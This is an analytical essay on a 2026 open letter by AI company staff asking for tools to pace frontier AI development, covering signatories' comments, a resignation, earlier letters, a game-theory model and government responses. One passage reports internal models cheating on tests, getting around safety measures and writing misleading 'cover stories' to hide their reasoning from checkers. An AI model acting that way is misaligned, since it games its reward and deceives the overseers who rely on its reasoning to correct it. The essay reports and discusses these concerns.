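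A few safety researchers said how they would use the time a delay would give them. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to keep new risks away from the public, and will eventually meet problems that take longer to solve. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google that works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, thought that problem could be solved with more research. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also at Google, said developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

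Several comments support Nate Soares's view that many signatories were thinking of human extinction. Grzelak, at Anthropic, wrote that developing technology "shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival". Edwards-Appell, an operations manager also at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing" to a race that makes existential risks more likely. Most commenters, though, did not write about extinction, and some raised other concerns. Surraco, at Anthropic, listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety.

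### Doubts about the tools

Seven commenters had reservations about the tools they were requesting. Joshua Achiam, for example, hoped the tools would not be excessive. Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, thought that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway because, if governments or companies were going to try it, a researched plan would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Song made much the same argument.

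Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown or pause put control of AI into a few hands, and wrote that a mechanism that avoids this would take time to design. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposed regulatory capture and did not trust any government with technology this powerful, but thought governments needed to understand what was coming.

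Brandon Houghton, also at OpenAI, thought rules covering only public models might push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders could not examine and only a few people could use. The companies would then be slowing public access without slowing frontier development.

Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the goal but wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Moore also wanted any agreement to be international and enforceable. These aims are hard to combine because a country that is behind has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind.

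About twenty of the 66 commenters asked for some kind of international effort, but only three named China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, was more hopeful, saying that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety, so "let's work with them". Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country could see that people in the other also wanted to slow down.

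Dean Ball gave a more practical answer outside the website, in a post that thezvi reprinted. He thought pacing could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, without a global mechanism, and that this agreement would sway many other countries.

None of this quite answers Christian Catalini's question about why China would wait. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, suggested the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a precedent. That treaty worked, but unlike with AI, companies could replace the harmful chemicals at a bearable cost and no country expected to gain military power by keeping them.

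Surraco wanted "binding regulatory oversight" immediately, arguing that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory testing in June, so this was closer to Anthropic's position than it may sound. But it differed from the request in the statement, which is for tools and doesn't mention regulation.

Deason, who evaluates models at Meta, made the simplest objection. She supported international cooperation but wanted "much more clarity" about what deliberately pacing AI would mean. Other commenters had different ideas of what it meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Atwood, Gao and Carroll all signed a request for the tools to pace AI, but between them they had in mind a change of priorities, a slowdown and a possible ban.

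A visitor to the website could easily have missed the doubts. On 29 July *Pacing the Frontier* had 76 comments but displayed only nine until the visitor asked for more. Gao's was first and Carroll's fifth, and none of the nine expressed reservations about pacing. The website also featured five comments higher up, including Song's, but cut hers off before she called pacing heavy-handed.

### How much research Claude already does

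Most of the comments are opinions about the future. Nicholas Joseph and Alex Cloud, both at Anthropic, also described what was already happening in their own work.

Joseph, the head of pretraining, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including building infrastructure, making code run more efficiently, and designing and analysing experiments. The first two are engineering, but designing an experiment is closer to deciding what is worth trying, the part of research that people might expect to keep for longest. Joseph didn't say how much of the design the models do or how well they do it, but he wrote that they had "significantly increased our rate of progress".

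Joseph has a better view of recursive self-improvement than almost anyone, and he was "not sure if or where it tops out". Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over this question. Each improvement in AI gives researchers a better assistant, but the easiest improvements get used up. If new ones become harder to find faster than the assistants get better, progress speeds up for a while and then levels off. If the assistants improve faster, progress keeps accelerating. Joseph wanted the ability to slow down because a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

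Cloud's comment describes writing code personally in the summer of 2025, with Claude suggesting additions and answering questions. A year later, Cloud had stopped writing code. Cloud now gives Claude high-level instructions, and Claude runs experiments to test Cloud's ideas faster than Cloud ever could alone.

So a person was still supplying the ideas. In the loop that the signatories fear, AI systems would supply those too, and Cloud thought AI development might eventually involve "almost no human input". Cloud was optimistic that a solution existed, but couldn't see how competition between AI companies would produce it.

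Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so its employees' praise is also good advertising, though advertisers don't usually ask for a way to slow down the product. Other evidence also fits what Joseph and Cloud described. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that staff used its strongest models "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks the models carry out on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One of those models, which the company called Model 2, was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so people outside the company couldn't see for themselves how much help its researchers were getting.

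There are hints of the same thing at OpenAI. In a post recorded by thezvi, Geoff Penington, who works there, said he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

Even people who measure AI progress for a living were surprised by its speed. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years at Google evaluating what AI systems can do, and still found the recent pace "a shock". Kaufmann wrote that AI was moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and that he was "personally quite scared".

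### The anonymous comments

Two of the five anonymous commenters worked at Meta, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had one each. For the most part, they revealed no more than the named commenters and were no harsher about their employers, though anonymity might have allowed them to be. No anonymous comment is as blunt as Edwards-Appell's, and none criticises the writer's own company as directly as Scholz's. Perhaps the named commenters felt safe enough to be frank. The most nervous signatories may also have not wanted to risk a comment, even anonymously.

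The Anthropic employee's comment is the exception. The writer was terrified by how unprepared society was, and had found that politicians and others outside the companies often suspected that claims about AI were marketing. Inside the companies, the writer said, people were debating whether AI would be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". One anonymous comment can't establish what everybody at Anthropic was debating, and Hadfield, for one, was much less worried. But the two-year figure isn't unusual, since Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote under his own name that many experts found an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

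One Meta employee, who would partly have agreed with the suspicious politicians, thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of frontier models. This person signed because hospitals and schools often have poor security, and had been protected from large-scale attacks by a shortage of people to carry them out. Even a moderately capable model removes that protection, because an attacker can run many copies of it day and night. By contrast, Song, a Meta vice-president who also signed, had cited her own tests as evidence of the models' hacking skills.

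The remaining three comments were milder. The second Meta employee favoured a proactive approach because AI's abilities improve in unpredictable leaps. The OpenAI employee wanted an international effort that didn't belong to any one company or country. The Google employee wanted people to spend time understanding AI, not just building it, even if the risk was very low, so that the employee's own children could have a full life.

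### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among those on the launch list who left no comment. He resigned publicly on 8 September, six weeks after the statement appeared, and announced that he was leaving the industry.

Coxon was 27, had studied mathematics, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He specialised in pretraining, the work that Joseph leads at Anthropic. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that the industry was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments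 stepped in or the companies slowed down together.

In his resignation post, he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to win the race because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

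In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he predicted that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Hadfield had described the same pressure in July. Coxon also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

His departure is strong evidence that he meant it. He left Anthropic after four months, shortly before it went public, and its employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six, so he probably gave up a great deal of money. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized that company at least as harshly.

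The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, though rarely from Anthropic. It was less common for colleagues who were staying to agree publicly, but Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who had signed the July statement, did so within a day or so.

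Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". As Nolan points out, Hubinger's estimate was close to those in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of AI.

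Hubinger and Marks also signed without leaving a comment on the launch list. Some of the signatories with the strongest views therefore left no comment, so signing without one did not necessarily mean being less worried than those who commented.

A week later, in *Cómo los empleados dentro de Anthropic y OpenAI vienen alertando*, Isaac (2026) credited employees with voicing public concern before their chief executives did. That is fair about the slowdown, which Gao and Clyde had wanted in July and which Amodei and Sam Altman came to support in September. But it is wrong about AI risk in general, since both chief executives had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and Anthropic had called for a way to pause a month before its staff's signatures became public.

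### Staff fears in November

In August a source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers at the AI companies after the Hugging Face incident, which *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as the start of a wider change in thinking. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates talked to Axios.

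They described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and more capable models are better at cheating, even when it means getting around a safety measure. The second is that researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was checking.

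Each problem makes the other worse, as with the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how many people were on each side. Though two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, it is a tiny share of the staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Mills doesn't give a number for "many" or say whether any of the sources had signed the July statement.

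Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety. Marks had written in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true, because an executive can be very worried about extinction and still underestimate the problems researchers are having with a particular model, or understand those problems and release the model anyway.

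Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but researchers like Joseph and Cloud could still use the models to build better ones. It would also produce the situation Houghton had warned about, in which a few people control the most capable systems out of public view. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

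Others thought that the companies should stop training new models entirely. In July, only Carroll's comment had come close to that.

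## Why support from executives at rival companies was treated as notable

The Next Web argued that *Pacing the Frontier* differed from earlier open letters because its signatories were the industry's own engineers and executives rather than outside critics. Axios similarly described a campaign that had passed from sceptics and academics to co-founders and chief scientists. Both had a point, but this was less new than they suggested, because chief executives and employees of AI companies had signed public warnings before July 2026, sometimes alongside their competitors.

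### Five earlier letters

The table compares the statement with five earlier letters.

| Date | Request | Who signed | Position of the leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Mostly academics and people from other technology companies | None agreed, and Altman criticised it |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Academics, AI researchers and executives | The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
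| June 2024 | Protection for staff who warn the public about AI | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous | No endorsement |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 50,000 people | No endorsement |
| February 2026 | Refuse certain military uses of AI | Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees | No endorsement |
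| July 2026 | Tools for pacing AI development | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day | Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The signatories of the March 2023 letter fit The Next Web's description of outside critics fairly well. The best known were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time. A few DeepMind researchers also signed, including Victoria Krakovna, who signed again in 2026.

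The extinction statement of May 2023 is harder to reconcile with the claim that such support was new. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the three leading companies, all signed that public warning, whereas only Amodei was on the launch list in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously, so John Schulman's reason for signing in 2026 had a precedent too.

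Meta is the main exception. TIME noted in 2023 that no Meta employees had signed the extinction statement. Dawn Song signed it, but as a professor at Berkeley. In 2026, 62 people from Meta were on the launch list, including its chief scientist.

Comparison with the June 2024 letter shows how much easier it had become for employees to speak. Of that letter's seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was still working for one of the companies. Two years later, 867 people signed the July statement by name on its first day. They included Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee and now worked at Anthropic.

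The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had far more support than the July statement, but from different people, and the heads of the frontier companies did not sign it. The Center for AI Safety described the October signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to stand with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers argued that government pressure could divide the companies only if employees at each didn't know where the others stood. The July statement rested on similar reasoning, but the employees in February were making demands of their own management.

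The July letter was new because more than a thousand current employees of competing companies, most of them signing by name, asked a government for the means to restrain their employers' main line of work, and two of those employers officially endorsed the request. Chief executives had signed warnings before, and staff had organised across companies, but none of the five earlier letters had a frontier company's official endorsement.

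### Agreement between rivals

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan it was "striking" that so many staff from different companies agreed, given the industry's "bitter rivalries". A competitor usually has a reason to contradict a rival's warning. If only Anthropic's staff had signed, OpenAI could have dismissed the statement as Anthropic's marketing, but it couldn't easily do so once its own chief scientist had signed it. The companies were also willing to disagree in public. Only days earlier, as Willison pointed out, Anthropic had not signed the open-weights letter.

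Agreement is weaker evidence, though, when the people who agree have a lot in common. Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike came from OpenAI, and Schulman worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Many signatories have read the same research and discussed it with the same people for years, so the 1,134 signatures are not all independent judgements. Johnston also overstated the agreement by calling it a "strong consensus", since no large company had much more than a tenth of its staff on the launch list.

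Rivals may also agree because they would all profit. The Next Web reported that critics see safety letters from large AI companies as attempts to keep smaller competitors out, though it called this an accusation, not a proven motive. O'Callahan (2026), a senior staff software engineer at Google who signed the letter, replied two days after publication in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that people looked for ulterior motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote.

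His testimony about his colleagues is some evidence, and more reliable than his guess about the critics. But even a sincere engineer can support a rule that happens to protect the company.

A better reply to the critics is that a limit on frontier development would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, whereas a company wants a barrier to entry to hold its competitors back. People at small challengers signed too, including the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and Inherent. But the critics could still be right about the details, because inspections cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a rule that held every company to the same rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage. The signatories didn't specify any tools, so nobody can tell yet which of these effects would be larger.

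### What insiders know

AI companies' employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as unreleased models and how much of the research those models do. Anthropic's engineers had already seen how much of its code Claude was writing before the company disclosed the figure in June (more than 80 per cent, according to Axios). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the letter almost seemed like "a call for help", in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted.

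They know more about the present than about the future. In the comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety evaluation platform at Meta, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. Meta's chief scientist thought something similar was already very close. The two may not have been forecasting quite the same thing, but a government would plan very differently for one year than for ten.

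Insiders have no special expertise in diplomacy or arms control, and reducing the risks of AI depends a good deal on both. Mathieu Lariviere, a technical project manager at Meta, called reducing the risks "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem". If he is right, learning that experts are worried is useful but doesn't bring a solution much closer.

Two readers who commented on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether politicians listen to people like the signatories. One was reminded of the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons and had little influence, even though physicists had built the bomb. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such statements extremely useful. This reader wrote that policymakers know they can't judge for themselves what matters in AI, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. These views are compatible,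 since a letter probably won't change the mind of a president who opposes international control of AI but can help a legislator who already wants to act.

### What it cost to sign

The signatories also seemed to be speaking against their own financial interest, and people tend to find such statements more believable. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Many employees of AI companies are paid partly in shares, which could lose value if development slowed.

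Most people risked very little by signing. They were asking for an option to slow down, and one more name on a list of a thousand hardly affects whether anyone uses it. Signing was probably riskier at Meta, whose chief executive was publicly complaining about doom, than at the two companies that endorsed the statement. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is much better evidence of his conviction than his signature.

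One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, citing OpenAI in November 2023. After the board fired Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. The signatories of July 2026 didn't threaten to do anything. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies' employees still have leverage but will probably lose it over time, which seems likely if AI systems take over more of their work.

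The cautious wording made the letter even easier to sign. Besides the objections to the opening sentence and to "emerging risks", Nate Soares disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He thought AI was more like an explosive. He also doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could restrain self-improving machines, and thought that listing them made the problem look manageable by ordinary means.

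Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but found it too harsh. He read the passage as claiming that security and oversight are necessary, not sufficient, and thought people could argue later about what else was needed. He thought the organisers had made about the best available trade-off between how much the text said and how many important people would sign it.

Vie McCoy of OpenAI is a good example of a signatory gained through compromise. McCoy opposed stopping AI development and promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause, yet signed, calling this the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". McCoy probably would not have signed Soares's version, which included the word "stop". A stronger text with fewer names might have been a better measure of how frightened employees were. But if the aim was to show rival companies that they could cooperate, it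 helped to have as many signatories as possible, including some who were not especially frightened.

### A game with two companies

Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. A simple game shows when such common knowledge would help. Two companies each choose whether to race or to pace, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company.

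| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 2 each | Company 4, rival 0 |
| Company paces | Company 0, rival 4 | 3 each |

If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. If the rival paces, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. The company gets more by racing in both cases, and so does its rival, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each by pacing together. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described this prisoner's dilemma in a comment, saying that by default each company and country gains by pushing the accelerator "all the way down", even if humanity would be better off with a slower arrival.

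In the game, a company that stopped would drop from 2 to 0, while its rival would rise to 4 and keep building the same technology. The danger would remain, and the technology would be left to whoever cared least about that danger. This also answers most of Steven Sinofsky's objection that the companies "could just stop". But Sinofsky was partly right, because real companies can also slow down a little. OpenAI paused a large training run in August and Anthropic later delayed one by at least six weeks, and neither appears to have lost its place among the leading companies.

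More trust would not solve the problem in this game. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will pace. On average it can expect

- 3*p* from pacing, and
- 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from racing.

Racing is worth more than pacing for every possible value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival would pace would do better by racing, so no number of signatures could change its choice.

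Now suppose an inspector can verify what both companies are doing, and there is a penalty of 2 for racing while the other company paces. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing, so neither company gains by breaking an agreement to pace. But if both are racing, a company that starts pacing alone still sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore now both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

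The outcome now depends on what each company expects its rival to do. Racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, while pacing is still worth 3*p*, so a company should pace if 3*p* is greater than 2, which means it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is more than two in three.

A bigger penalty makes this easier. With a penalty of *f*, the company should pace if

*p* > 2 / (1 + *f*).

A penalty of 3 lowers the requirement from two-thirds to a half, while weak inspection raises it. If the inspector catches only half of the cheating, a penalty of 2 averages only 1. The lone racer can then expect 3, the same as for pacing, and so loses nothing by breaking the agreement.

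Tools for verification and enforcement would change the payoffs, while a signature changes expectations, which matter only once the payoffs are right. In comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI worried about a race "unless we change companies' default incentives", and Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once everyone knew that everyone else wanted to slow down. In the game, the coordination Klingner described depends on somebody first changing companies' incentives.

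### Why the list had to be public

Even if the managers of both companies would like to pace and an inspector is in place, each company may still race if it thinks the other doesn't know about its wish to pace and will race to protect itself. Chang Sun of OpenAI was worried about companies and countries moving as fast as they can "out of fear of what other actors will do".

A private survey of employees might have shown as much support as the statement did, but it wouldn't have removed that fear, because neither company could be sure the other had seen the results. With a public list, OpenAI's managers can see that Anthropic's chief executive signed, and they know Anthropic's managers can see that OpenAI's chief scientist did too.

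At least a few people outside the companies changed their expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, published new probabilities for how the world would handle advanced AI, which Mowshowitz described as substantially more optimistic than the old ones. Kokotajlo said the change was largely a response to that day's news and stressed that the numbers were guesses. Mowshowitz became more hopeful too, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could get so much support.

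The expectations of the people who run the companies matter most in the game, and the July statement's effect on them is harder to see. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but the summer's security incidents could explain that on their own. A list of employees is also only a rough guide to what a company will do. The endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI are a better guide, though neither endorsement included a promise to slow down.

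Pacing is harder to justify when more companies are involved. Suppose a company has four rivals, and the agreement fails if any one of them races. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just short of the two-thirds the company needs, so it should race even though it trusts each rival. In July, Google and Meta had not endorsed the statement and nobody from xAI was on the launch list, so no company had grounds for nearly that much confidence.

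A government could avoid the problem by punishing any company that raced, whatever the others did. With a penalty above 2, pacing would be the better choice in both columns of the table, so companies would no longer need to guess what their rivals would do. But a government can punish only companies within its jurisdiction.

### Whether China would wait

Christian Catalini's question about China is the most difficult objection because no inspector can fine China or the United States. If one country broke an agreement, about the only penalty would be for the other to start racing again.

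That can be enough if the game goes on for many rounds. A country that cheats gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, when both are racing. A country that keeps pacing gets 3 every time. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, pacing is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A country should therefore keep the agreement if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

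Recursive self-improvement could make this argument fail, because a country that cheated for a few months might get so far ahead that there were no later rounds in which to punish it. An agreement would then depend on detecting cheating very early. Verification therefore matters more between countries than between companies in one country, where courts can still act afterwards.

O'Callahan accepted that an agreement with China would be very hard to reach, but he didn't think that was a reason not to try. He said he generally despised the Chinese Communist Party, but noted that it talks about AI safety and control, and thought keeping control of AI was as much in its interest as in anyone's. He also argued that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the rest of the world would notice if they stopped. In that respect, he thought, it is easier for Americans to trust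 them than the other way round.

His last argument is weaker than it looks, because published weights show only what a company has released. The company could keep a stronger model to itself and use it for research, which is the situation that worried the signatories.

O'Callahan was more persuasive about people who want America to "win the AI race". He asked what the finish line was supposed to be, and why anyone should expect to control something far more intelligent than themselves. In the game, this challenges the payoff of 4 for racing alone. If the lone racer ends up with a system it can't control, that payoff may be worth less than 3, and it should then prefer to pace with its rival even without a penalty. Fear can still lead people to race. Alex Zhao of OpenAI gave the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists went ahead with the first nuclear test after considering whether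 it might ignite the atmosphere.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Tim Fist noted that the signatories hadn't given lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risks. Fist suggested starting with better government monitoring of AI and stricter enforcement of the export controls on chips. Effective controls would slow China's progress, making pacing less risky for America. Mowshowitz supported both steps but warned against relying on them alone, because diplomacy takes time.

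### What governments did

The US government was already intervening when the statement appeared. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. According to Nolan, the models stayed suspended for several weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit access by tier.

Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought this was a poor way to handle an emergency. He wrote that officials had improvised with a trade rule never meant for AI, which left them no option between inaction and a shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he argued. Song and Danny Sawyer made a similar argument when they explained why they had signed the statement.

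The Next Web reported that Lieu had linked the statement to his bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The statement can't have inspired the bill, because Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced it five days earlier, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

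That would give the government control over individual systems but wouldn't limit how fast companies built new ones. It is also a national measure, whereas the signatories wanted an international effort. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because of the hacking by AI agents, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

State lawmakers came closer to the signatories' request. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The wording is very close to the statement's. But the sponsors wanted the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and on their own. In the two-company game, such an agreement has no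 inspector or penalty, so each company would still have a reason to break it.

The White House also chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Two of these companies had nobody on the letter's launch list. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

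The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

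Auditors could become a first step towards verification, since somebody has to be inside a company to check what it is doing. But the controls have a narrower purpose than pacing. They are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A company could therefore meet every deadline without slowing its AI development.

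There is little sign that the July statement led to the accord. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and neither Basu nor the Reuters story mentions the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on the signatures more openly than any other politician, citing them in August when he demanded that the companies stop.
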